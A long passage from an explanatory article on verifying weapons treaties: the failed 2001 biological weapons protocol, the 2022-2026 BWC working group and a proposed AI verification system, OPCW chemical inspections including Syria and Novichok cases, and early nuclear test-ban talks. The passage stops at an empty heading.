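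The trials are good evidence that a company can admit inspectors without giving away its secrets, but weaker evidence that visits would expose a cheat, since no host was trying to conceal a weapons programme. Iraq was a harder test, though UN inspectors had much wider powers there after the 1991 Gulf War. Rosenberg says they quickly noticed when a site did not fit its stated purpose, but found it harder to obtain proof. Trials at commercial plants also could not settle Mahley's concern about secret defence work.

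American companies worried most about losing proprietary microbe strains, and the composite text met that concern by ruling out sampling on ordinary visits. Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging industry's criticism to hide their own objections. She was campaigning for the protocol, which is a reason to treat her accusation with caution. But the American trade associations were taking no public position by mid-2001, and European companies, some of which belonged to the same multinationals as the American ones, had helped their governments develop policies supporting the protocol.

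### Export controls and the other objectors

Mahley's remaining complaint was about trade. The Australia Group is an informal group of countries that coordinate their controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Some developing countries saw such controls as a barrier to peaceful technology, and Mahley quoted one delegation's demand that members dissolve any parallel export-control regimes once the protocol took effect. He replied that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

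Tóth had already left that demand out. His text required states to review and report on their controls and to declare exports of certain equipment, but it let each government decide what those controls would be. On this point the United States was objecting mainly to what other countries wanted, though it had reason to expect them to keep asking for it.

Rissanen (2001), in *Chair's "Composite Text" Receives Mixed Reaction*, reports objections from China, Cuba and Pakistan in April 2001. China objected to the clarification visits, the voting rules for investigations, the thresholds for declaring sites and the provisions on transfers. Rosenberg also lists Iran and Libya as critics. None of the five rejected the text outright, and American negotiators stayed silent throughout the April and May session, so the critics did not have to say what they would finally accept. According to Disarmament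 Diplomacy, the governments least happy with Tóth's compromises insisted that the only permissible basis for negotiation was the rolling text, which still contained all their old demands in brackets.

### The December conference and the surviving mandate

The talks collapsed after Mahley's statement, and the dispute continued at the fifth review conference that November. Letters containing anthrax had just killed five people in the United States, but the American position did not change. On 7 December, the last day, the American delegation proposed that the conference end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and hold annual meetings instead. Many delegations refused, and the members adjourned for a year without a final declaration.

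The members met again in November 2002. Sims (2003), in *Biological Disarmament Diplomacy in The Doldrums*, reports that they adopted a single decision, to hold meetings each year from 2003 to 2005, and left the rest of the review undone. Borrie, in *The Limits of Modest Progress*, thinks this modest programme helped restore some confidence among them, but it did not reopen negotiations on verification.

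The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, but no conference has ended its 1994 mandate, which still stands in law. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that when members created a new working group in 2022, they stated that it did not "supersede, supplant or change" the older group's mandate. The consensus rule that had allowed one government to stop the protocol also prevented that government from abolishing the group set up to write it. Any member can still block the use of the mandate.

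### Why the attempt failed

Biology explains much of the difficulty of verification, but not why the protocol failed in 2001. Weapons laboratories were just as hard to tell from peaceful ones in 1994, when Mahley told the special conference that the United States fully supported a protocol, and in July 1998, when the United States joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a permanent organisation.

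Mahley maintained that American concerns dated from the first sessions in 1995. Pearson and colleagues doubted this, because the United States had submitted only about 16 of the group's more than 450 working papers, against 78 from South Africa, and few of the American papers had suggested opposition to the whole approach. Rosenberg's account of Washington explains how the concerns could have existed but rarely appeared in the papers. Clinton wanted a protocol but did not make it a priority, and mid-level officials from competing agencies blocked one another for six years. The United States could therefore endorse the protocol in public while its negotiators tried to weaken it.

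President George W. Bush's administration ended that deadlock in 2001. Its policy review, which Mahley directed, reportedly found 38 substantive problems with the composite text. American demands may have caused some of them. According to Rosenberg, the United States had insisted on limiting the declaration of defence sites, banning sampling during visits and giving the host control over access. It had also changed the purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to increasing confidence in their consistency. The text was weak partly because Tóth had tried to keep American support.

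In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Mahley was saying that deterring a cheat would require more access than his country could safely give. The trial visits suggest that he underestimated how much access companies could allow, but they do not show that this much access would have deterred a cheat.

The members might have failed to agree on the protocol even if the United States had not rejected it. According to Tucker's review, *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, Jez Littlewood judged in his 2005 history, *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution*, that the protocol was further from completion than some accounts written after the collapse had claimed. He also found it weaker than its supporters said and stronger than its critics did. Like the United States, China and the other objectors could block consensus, but they had not yet had to decide whether to do so.

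The willing states could still have concluded a protocol among themselves. Pearson and colleagues urged them to finish it that year and keep asking the United States to reconsider, and more than 50 governments had just supported the text. But they would have opened their own laboratories to inspection while the United States, which had the largest biological defence programme, stayed outside, and they did not go ahead.

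## The attempt since 2022 to reopen biological weapons verification

After the protocol failed, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention kept meeting every year but no longer negotiated over verification. Their experts discussed subjects such as national laws, laboratory security and disease surveillance. In 2006 the sixth review conference gave the treaty its own staff, an Implementation Support Unit of three people who organise the meetings and collect the annual declarations. The failed protocol would have created an organisation of about 250 people. More states now send in declarations, though still nobody checks them. CBW Events (2025) reports 117 for 2025, about 62% of the members and the sixth record in a row.

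### The 2022 decision

The ninth review conference opened in November 2022, a few weeks after the Security Council rejected Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said the conference had succeeded "against all odds". The members agreed by consensus to create a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to all members.

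The decision, which the BWC Working Group reprints in its draft report, tells the group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". It lists seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance;
- developments in science and technology;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national implementation;
- help for a state that faces a biological attack;
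- the treaty's organisation and finances.

The group can only make recommendations. It must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the tenth review conference in 2027, or to an earlier special conference, which would then decide what to do. A single government could therefore block any measure at either stage.

Putting seven topics into one report also ties verification to other disputes. Article X of the convention gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries care more about this than about inspections. The 2022 conference therefore asked for designs for two new bodies, one to promote cooperation and one to give scientific advice. Combining the topics gives governments that are indifferent to verification a reason to keep talking, but it also lets a trade dispute delay the verification text.

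### Sixty days of meetings

The conference allotted the group 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026, 60 in all, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group missed that date, closing its seventh session on 12 December 2025 without a final report. By then it had used 45 days and had only just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. Delegates had formally agreed about half the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

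Delegates then began to reach agreement faster. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the share of text they had agreed, formally or informally, rose from about 60% to 75% during an extra session in February. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the share had reached 93.5% by the end of the August session, with five meeting days remaining.

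These percentages overstate how close the group was to finishing. They measure the quantity of text, and the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had warned in February that the remainder might be the hardest part. Any delegation may also withdraw its agreement to a paragraph if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, Meyer asked the full meeting to confirm paragraphs that delegations had already accepted in informal talks. A delegation objected to the first one, and objections to others followed. He closed the meeting early and told everyone to go home and "think about if they want to be serious".

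CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction. In August, the United States alone refused a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific advisers, and it resisted letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund.

The most stubborn disagreement is over controls on transfers of biological equipment, and has little to do with verification. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell to them, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. The same disagreement ran through the protocol talks of the 1990s. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, also found transfer controls "deeply contested"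 at the end of the August session.

### What the draft offers on verification

The draft contains no inspections, no compulsory declarations and no inspectorate. On verification, it recommends setting up another working group.

The idea came from the diplomats the chair had asked to lead on the subject. In 2023 they proposed that any verification arrangement should be politically palatable, technologically feasible and financially viable. CBW Events reports that they found common ground on the need for some kind of verification but wide differences over how to do it, and concluded that the details needed to be discussed in a separate forum.

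Under the draft of 1 October 2025, that forum would develop measures "aimed at building confidence in compliance, and detecting and deterring non-compliance", which is more ambitious than the 2001 protocol's language on random visits. It would consider on-site and off-site methods, mandatory declarations, ways of investigating an allegation quickly, and a possible permanent organisation. It could also reconsider measures that earlier groups had identified, presumably including the 21 that government experts assessed in 1993. The draft suggests 20 meeting days a year, a figure still in brackets, and encourages members to run trials with industry and report the results.

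The delegations have argued at length about what this future group may discuss. In February 2026 the United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Others wanted it to cover "all provisions of the Convention", for some including Article X, so that verifiers would also check whether rich members were sharing their technology. On the last day in August, a Dutch diplomat offered three short paragraphs modelled on Article I, covering banned activities, germs and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. A United Nations transcript shows that the meeting accepted them within minutes. The diplomat said the text avoided prescribing too much of what the experts should discuss.

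Even if everything goes well, inspections are many years away. The further group would report to the eleventh review conference, which Meyer expects in 2032, unless members call a special conference sooner. If the 2032 conference opened negotiations on a protocol, and they took six years, as long as the talks that collapsed in 2001, the text would be ready in 2038. States would then have to ratify it.

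The October draft would make more immediate changes to the support unit. It would make permanent the temporary fourth post added in 2022 and create three more. A staff of seven could help governments with their declarations and serve the new advisory bodies, but it would be too small to carry out inspections and would have no right to do so.

### Must every measure be legally binding?

Some delegations say that verification works only if it is legally binding and that anything less is a distraction. Others accept that the core must be binding but want to add voluntary measures around it. In February the two sides disagreed over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which the 2022 conference had chosen to avoid prejudging the question. After several proposed amendments and a round of consultations, the Dutch facilitator concluded that the chair's original wording was the best basis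 for further work. The United States raised the issue again in August.

Experience with the convention supports those who want binding rules. The annual declarations are not legally required, and for decades most members did not send them. Voluntary visits are also unlikely to catch a state that is cheating, because it can decline to host one. States that accept a binding protocol remain obliged to give each other access even after a change of government or a diplomatic quarrel.

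But if every measure must be binding, none can start until a protocol has been negotiated and ratified, which takes years. Voluntary visits could begin next month. The trial visits of the 1990s were non-binding, and they produced some of the best available evidence on whether a company can admit inspectors and keep its secrets. The October draft recommends voluntary transparency exercises, though not as a substitute for verification.

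The history of the protocol makes compromise harder. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* identifies China, Iran and Russia as the main advocates of what it calls the traditional approach. The few states in this camp blame the treaty's weaknesses mainly on the American decision in 2001 to reject the protocol. A government that believes this has reason to see voluntary measures as a way for Washington to avoid the obligations it refused then. But a government that wants no system at all can also demand a fully binding one, knowing that others will not agree, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart.

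### Who may decide between review conferences?

The members hold a review conference every five years and a shorter meeting every year. Under the 2022 decision, the annual meetings handle budgets and organisation. Many delegations want these meetings to make substantive decisions too, so the treaty can keep up with advances in biology. Others, including Russia, want to reserve those decisions for review conferences.

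Whether annual meetings can act on verification matters because each failure can delay the work by years. Suppose the future group finishes its inspection rules in 2029. If an annual meeting could adopt them or send them on to formal negotiations, work could continue that December. If only a review conference could do so, the rules would wait until 2032, and a single objection there could delay them until 2037. Members could shorten the wait by requesting a special conference, as they did in the 1990s, but they would first have to organise a majority to support the request.

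The annual meeting has been given more to do before. In 2016, the eighth review conference could not agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the following year's meeting, which adopted one for 2018 to 2020. Since 2022, however, the annual meetings have only taken the formal decisions needed for the next year's sessions. Russia's objection to how observers might take part has prevented the members from adopting rules of procedure, and without those rules they cannot hold a substantive discussion.

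The delegations disagree even over small details. In August they considered how to replace a scientific adviser who leaves mid-term. Russia accepted the whole paragraph on this except a bracketed phrase, "or at the meeting of states parties". Under the eventual compromise, the members meet "informally" to choose a replacement.

Giving annual meetings more power would let members try again after one year instead of five, but each state would keep its veto because these meetings also work by consensus. In August, Meyer set aside this question and the role of consensus in the new bodies so that the rest of the talks could progress. That left both issues for the last five days.

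### The American proposal for an AI system

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it, or whether states would have to open any laboratory to it.

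The working group has done little to fill in these details. The verification section of its draft, issued eight days after the speech, does not mention an AI system, although it would let the further group study new technologies that make verification easier. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August sessions describe American delegates arguing about the scope and legal status of verification, but they describe no American design for an AI verifier. When the August session opened, its only working paper was from Iran.

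Such a system could still be useful. The off-site measures that the government experts studied in 1993 would produce far more material than a staff of four could read. Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientists' papers, its equipment purchases and its disease reports, in any language, and pick out a vaccine plant that has bought more fermenters than its products require. Other members would then have something specific to ask about under Article V.

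It could not show whether the answer was true. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant sites, five of which do weapons work, and a system flags 90% of the guilty sites and 2% of the innocent ones. These figures are invented, and the accuracy is generous. The system would flag about 204 sites, of which only four or five would be guilty. Someone would have to visit the flagged sites to find out which, and under the present treaty no state has to let them in. A government that knows what the software looks for can also supply it with innocent-looking records, much as Biopreparat kept a civilian front.

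More revealing data, such as production logs or laboratory camera footage, would reduce false alarms. But states would have to agree to provide it, and they would face the same dispute over secrets that helped defeat the protocol. AI might make that dispute worse, because software that can infer a weapons programme from a plant's records can probably infer trade secrets from them too.

An American model that reads open sources is a form of monitoring, and the United States can build one without the other parties' consent. It becomes verification only if they accept it as part of an agreed process for judging compliance. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American system's output, and the United States would surely treat a Russian system the same way. The members have so far struggled to agree on what a working group may discuss, and they would also have to agree on the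 data, access to the software and what happens after an alert.

### The final session

Bencini, the former conference president, spoke to the working group on 21 August 2026. He was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said the members would then go back to where they had been in 2021, before the conference that created the group, "because we are not going to repeat what we have done here".

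In *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie of CBW Events similarly doubts that many states would pay for four more years of talks after a failure. Some delegates were already asking whether a different forum might serve better, and Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. Using it would avoid the quarrel over technology sharing, since it contains no promise to share technology. But the Protocol covers only use, so better investigations under it would do nothing about secret production, which the Soviet Union got away with for two decades.

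The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and runs until 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message on the first day, urged the delegates to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could receive their recommendations. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) adds that he listed the lack of any way to verify compliance among the convention's weaknesses. As of 7 December, the group had not adopted its report. The members' annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

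## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its built-in inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and the talks went on until 1992. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using these weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It has 193 members and its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

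### Two decades of talks

Governments valued chemical weapons more than biological ones. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and each superpower still held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, governments could gain more by cheating successfully, so a deal needed a better chance of catching them. Inspectors would also have to enter ordinary chemical plants around the world.

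By 1980, an American-Soviet working group had discussed a rough design that included a secretariat, a conference of all members, and both routine and challenge inspections, according to *Genesis and Historical Development* from NACWC, the Indian authority that carries out the treaty. But the talks ended that year with the Soviet Union still unwilling to accept compulsory visits.

In February 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush told the disarmament committee in Geneva that the United States wanted systematic international inspection of stocks, production plants and destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline* records that the Americans then invited the other delegations to Utah to see how inspectors could verify destruction. Fifty diplomats came from 30 countries, but the Soviet Union and all its allies except Romania declined.

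Bush presented a complete draft treaty in April 1984. Its most demanding article would have allowed "anywhere, anytime" inspections, on 24 hours' notice, of any site a government owned or controlled. Soviet negotiators objected that this covered every factory in their country but left out private American ones. By July their ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, was saying a treaty might be "even further away" than before, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (Papers Past). Some American officials had reportedly backed the demand because they expected Moscow to refuse. Even so, the draft became the basis of the negotiating text.

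Iraq's war with Iran made the talks more urgent. UN investigators found evidence of mustard gas and nerve agent on Iranian battlefields in March 1984, and in March 1988 Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of people, mostly Kurdish civilians, in Halabja. Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, so it was already breaking a ban on using chemical weapons. A speech about an Iraqi attack on the Iranian town of Sardasht, reprinted in IDSA's *CBW Magazine* (2025), credits such atrocities with uniting governments behind a treaty. The atrocities probably sped up the treaty, but Bush had set out the American terms a year before the UN's finding, and the Soviet change of policy had other causes.

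That change came in August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister told the Geneva conference that his country would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also about to accept inspectors under the INF Treaty. In October foreign diplomats toured the Soviet chemical weapons base at Shikhany.

### Rehearsals and an American retreat

Arms control treaties had rarely had much direct effect on private companies, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators during the 1980s and helped shape the rules on trade secrets and on which plants to declare. Chemical makers had their own reasons to help. They disliked the publicity and export controls that followed Western firms'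 sales of weapons ingredients to Iraq.

In February 1989 the United States held a three-day trial inspection at a private chemical plant to find out whether routine visits could build confidence without disrupting production. The Soviet Union and other countries then ran trials in their own industries. Britain practised challenge inspections at its military sites and found that a host could cover equipment or close some rooms and still answer the inspectors' questions. Negotiators built the treaty's managed access rules on this experience.

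The United States began to have second thoughts about its own proposal once Moscow agreed to inspections anywhere, which could bring foreign inspectors into American nuclear weapons plants and intelligence sites. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a form of challenge inspection that gave the host more time and more control. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a conservative think tank's brief against the treaty, calls this a unilateral concession that put the talks on "the fast track". The brief objects to the concession, but its account of the effect is plausible. The Americans had already made another concession in May, less than three months after the Gulf War, when they promised to destroy all their stocks and give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

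In June 1992 the German chair of the talks, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, issued a complete text with his own compromises on the remaining disputes. Conference on Disarmament (1992) explains those compromises, which covered challenge inspections, checks on industry, voting in the governing council and the procedure for amendments. Von Wagner succeeded largely because the United States accepted his text within about a month. Tóth tried the same method nine years later for the biological weapons protocol and failed.

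The long wait therefore gave governments time to test the inspections before promising them, and it lasted until the Soviet Union was ready to admit inspectors. But it also meant that no global treaty banned making or storing chemical weapons until the 1990s, so Iraq could build its arsenal without violating such a treaty, and the United States resumed production in 1987. A quick ban without inspectors might not have stopped Iraq, which ignored the Geneva Protocol, but it would have made the companies' sales harder to defend.

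### Building the organisation before the treaty took effect

Members' first declarations would be due 30 days after the treaty entered into force, so someone had to be ready to check them. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) therefore came with a separate text establishing a Preparatory Commission. All signatories could join it, and they shared its costs. The commission began meeting in The Hague in February 1993, a month after 130 countries had signed the treaty.

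The commission's expert groups wrote the procedures for carrying out the treaty, including declaration forms, inspection manuals and rules for handling confidential information, and listed the equipment inspectors could carry. A provisional secretariat recruited and trained the first inspectors. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary provided that ratification on 31 October 1996, so the staff knew the start date six months ahead. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty entered into force, and inspections began in June.

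The commission could not settle some questions. Members argued until 2009, for example, over how dilute a mixture of certain toxic chemicals must be for a company to be exempt from declaring it. Inspections went ahead anyway, because states had already accepted the inspectorate and the duty to admit its inspectors, and only the details were open. In the biological talks, a dispute like this could have held up the entire protocol.

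### Schedules, declarations and routine inspections

The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to harm people with it, whether or not the chemical appears on a list. The lists, known as schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. States declare their weapons and any past production plants, and every year they report on the industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities. They also report on plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because the owners could convert some of these plants to weapons production.

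OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025:

| Type of site | Chemicals | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which can make ink or mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale commercial use, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide | 10 |
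| Other chemical production plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. Schedule 3 sites and the other plants get 120 hours' notice and a visit of about a day. The inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's equipment and records, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Coverage is thin for the last group. In the early 2010s, the OPCW counted nearly 5,000 sites that it could inspect, about 85% of them in this category. If that is still roughly right, 130 visits a year mean that each of these plants is inspected on average once every 33 years or so. At that time, the OPCW decided to raise its annual total to 241 inspections by 2014. It carried out 200 in both 2024 and 2025, and plans to return to 241 in 2027.

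### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only the sites that states declare, but Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accuser submits its reasons, and the head of the OPCW must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

The organisation's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Under the failed biological protocol, an accuser would instead have needed a majority in favour before a suspected facility could be inspected.

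The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles, so driving evidence away is risky. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours. The managed access rules let the host remove papers or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that the inspectors choose, much like the rules later drafted for the biological protocol.

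No state had asked for a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred to request technical help or set up special missions, usually with the consent of the country concerned.

An accuser has good reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. It must reveal some of its evidence, its target may retaliate with a request of its own, and inspectors who find nothing may seem to clear a guilty state. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. A request would at least have tested the procedure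 while Syria was under suspicion.

The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating even if nobody requests one, but this effect can't be measured. The threat probably weakens when inspections go unused. In 2025, 51 members had still not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use.

The United States also limited its own exposure to inspection. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty contains no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who refused one would put the country in breach. The country also submitted its industry declarations three years late, in 2000. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so the refusal power is untested, but other governments now have a precedent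 for passing similar laws.

### What the inspectors verified

A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. Eight countries had declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW (2025) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. They also confirmed that members had destroyed 74 declared production facilities and converted the other 23 to peaceful use.

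Destroying the chemical weapons took much longer than the negotiators had intended. The treaty's final deadline, including extensions, was April 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Inspectors could not make either country work faster, but they could tell the other members how much was left. By contrast, no international inspectors ever confirmed that the Soviet Union's biological weapons were gone.

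Some old chemical weapons remain in China, where Japan's army abandoned large numbers of chemical shells during the Second World War. By January 2026, Japan had destroyed about 86% of the 174,417 declared items.

By September 2019, inspectors had carried out 4,007 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to a United Nations paper. These inspections make it harder to misuse a declared plant, but a government can still leave things out of its declaration, as Syria did.

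### Syria and the poisonings

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW staff soon found that the declaration did not match what they saw in Syria. They eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions.

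The Syrian air force used sarin again in 2017. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), an article on a Middle East news site, concludes that the government had either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that documents and interviews confirmed the old suspicion that the former government had deliberately left many important parts of its programme out of the declaration.

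Finding the rest is slow even with a cooperative host. By March 2026 OPCW staff had closed only seven of the 26 issues, and more than 100 locations might still need a visit. That January they went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious gas cylinders and learned that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. There has been progress since. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August. In November Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under their supervision, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a report from the Syrian state news agency.

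Syria is the treaty's worst failure, because it kept part of its arsenal after joining and killed people with it. The OPCW's staff doubted Syria's declaration within about a year and could identify the inconsistencies in it, but the other governments could not agree on enforcement. By contrast, outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological programme only when a defector described it, 14 years after the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate.

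Small quantities are a harder problem, because a few grams of nerve agent fit in a perfume bottle. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. OPCW laboratories confirmed which chemical it was. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. The certificate was accurate but covered only what Russia had declared.

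Novichok was used again in 2020, against the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived. The Trench's *OPCW*, a report on the members' 2021 meeting, mentions a joint statement on the case by 55 states. None of them requested a challenge inspection. Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments announced that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on the treaty's schedules, but the OPCW's head responded that the treaty covers the use of any toxic chemical to kill.

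### Powers added by vote

The original inspectors could determine whether a chemical attack had taken place, but they had no standing instruction to name the attacker. From 2015, a joint UN-OPCW panel named those responsible for attacks in Syria under a Security Council mandate. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in 2017.

Britain and its allies then took the question to the treaty's own members, none of whom can veto the group's decisions. The members are supposed to seek consensus, but if they cannot reach it, they may decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

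Russia argued that the decision went beyond what the treaty allowed. In its view, only the Security Council could assign responsibility for an attack, and giving that task to the OPCW required a formal amendment. A single negative vote can block an amendment, so Russia could have stopped the change if an amendment had been required.

Supporters replied that the treaty already authorises the conference of members to take the measures needed to ensure compliance and to give the staff additional tasks. The treaty's inspection rules also require investigators of an attack to report anything that might identify the weapon's origin. And the new team would only report its findings to the members and the UN, not try or punish anyone. The treaty's text supports this position better than the opponents', although the negotiators of 1992 had not planned for a team to name culprits.

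The vote could not make Syria cooperate. The Investigation and Identification Team had no access to the country until February 2025 and relied on samples, witnesses and other evidence obtained elsewhere. It still attributed several attacks to Assad's forces, including the use of sarin in 2017. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

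In April 2021 the members responded to the team's findings by suspending Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The Executive Council restored its rights by consensus in July 2026, on a proposal with 66 sponsors, according to Eyon's report for the state news agency, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026).

The members have also changed the schedules through a simpler procedure for technical matters, which binds every member without a new round of ratifications. They first used it in November 2019, to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1. They adopted two proposals by consensus, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. Making these agents as weapons was already illegal, but no routine check covered them until the change took effect in June 2020. States must now declare any production of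 them and open it to inspection.

The 2018 decision created a standing investigation only for Syria. Ukraine asked for a similar team in July 2025, accusing Russia of using chemical weapons on the battlefield. Laboratories had found a riot control agent in samples from the front. The treaty bans the use of such agents as a method of warfare, but inspectors do not routinely check states' stocks of them. According to a news report reprinted by IDSA (2025), the OPCW told Ukraine to take the proposal to the other members, since a majority might have to approve it. In March 2026 the OPCW's head repeated that members would have to decide on any such investigation case by case.

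## Nuclear test bans, where verification came later

The chemical weapons negotiators waited until governments would accept inspectors. In the nuclear testing talks, governments first signed agreements they could already check and negotiated the rest later. The partial ban of 1963 left out underground tests, which seemed to need inspectors. A 1974 treaty limited the size of those tests, and governments added inspections to it in 1990. The full ban of 1996 has a worldwide monitoring network, although the treaty is still not in force.

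### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors each year.

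The United States and the Soviet Union spent years haggling over how many inspections to allow each year. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, when the United States had suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that in December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President John F. Kennedy that he would allow inspections after all, but no more than two or three. The Americans came down to ten and then to seven, and the talks stalled there.

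Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about the number of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Washington maintained that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, argued that seismology had improved enough to make the American demand look unwarranted. A compromise of five inspections might not have saved the talks, because the two sides had not agreed on what the inspectors would be allowed to do.

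That summer the negotiators dropped underground tests from the draft, which removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow, as JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They finished in 12 days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where states could watch for them without entering one another's territory. American and Soviet testing moved underground and continued for almost three decades. The parties had promised in the preamble to keep seeking a full ban, but they took 33 years to conclude one.

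### A signed limit without inspectors

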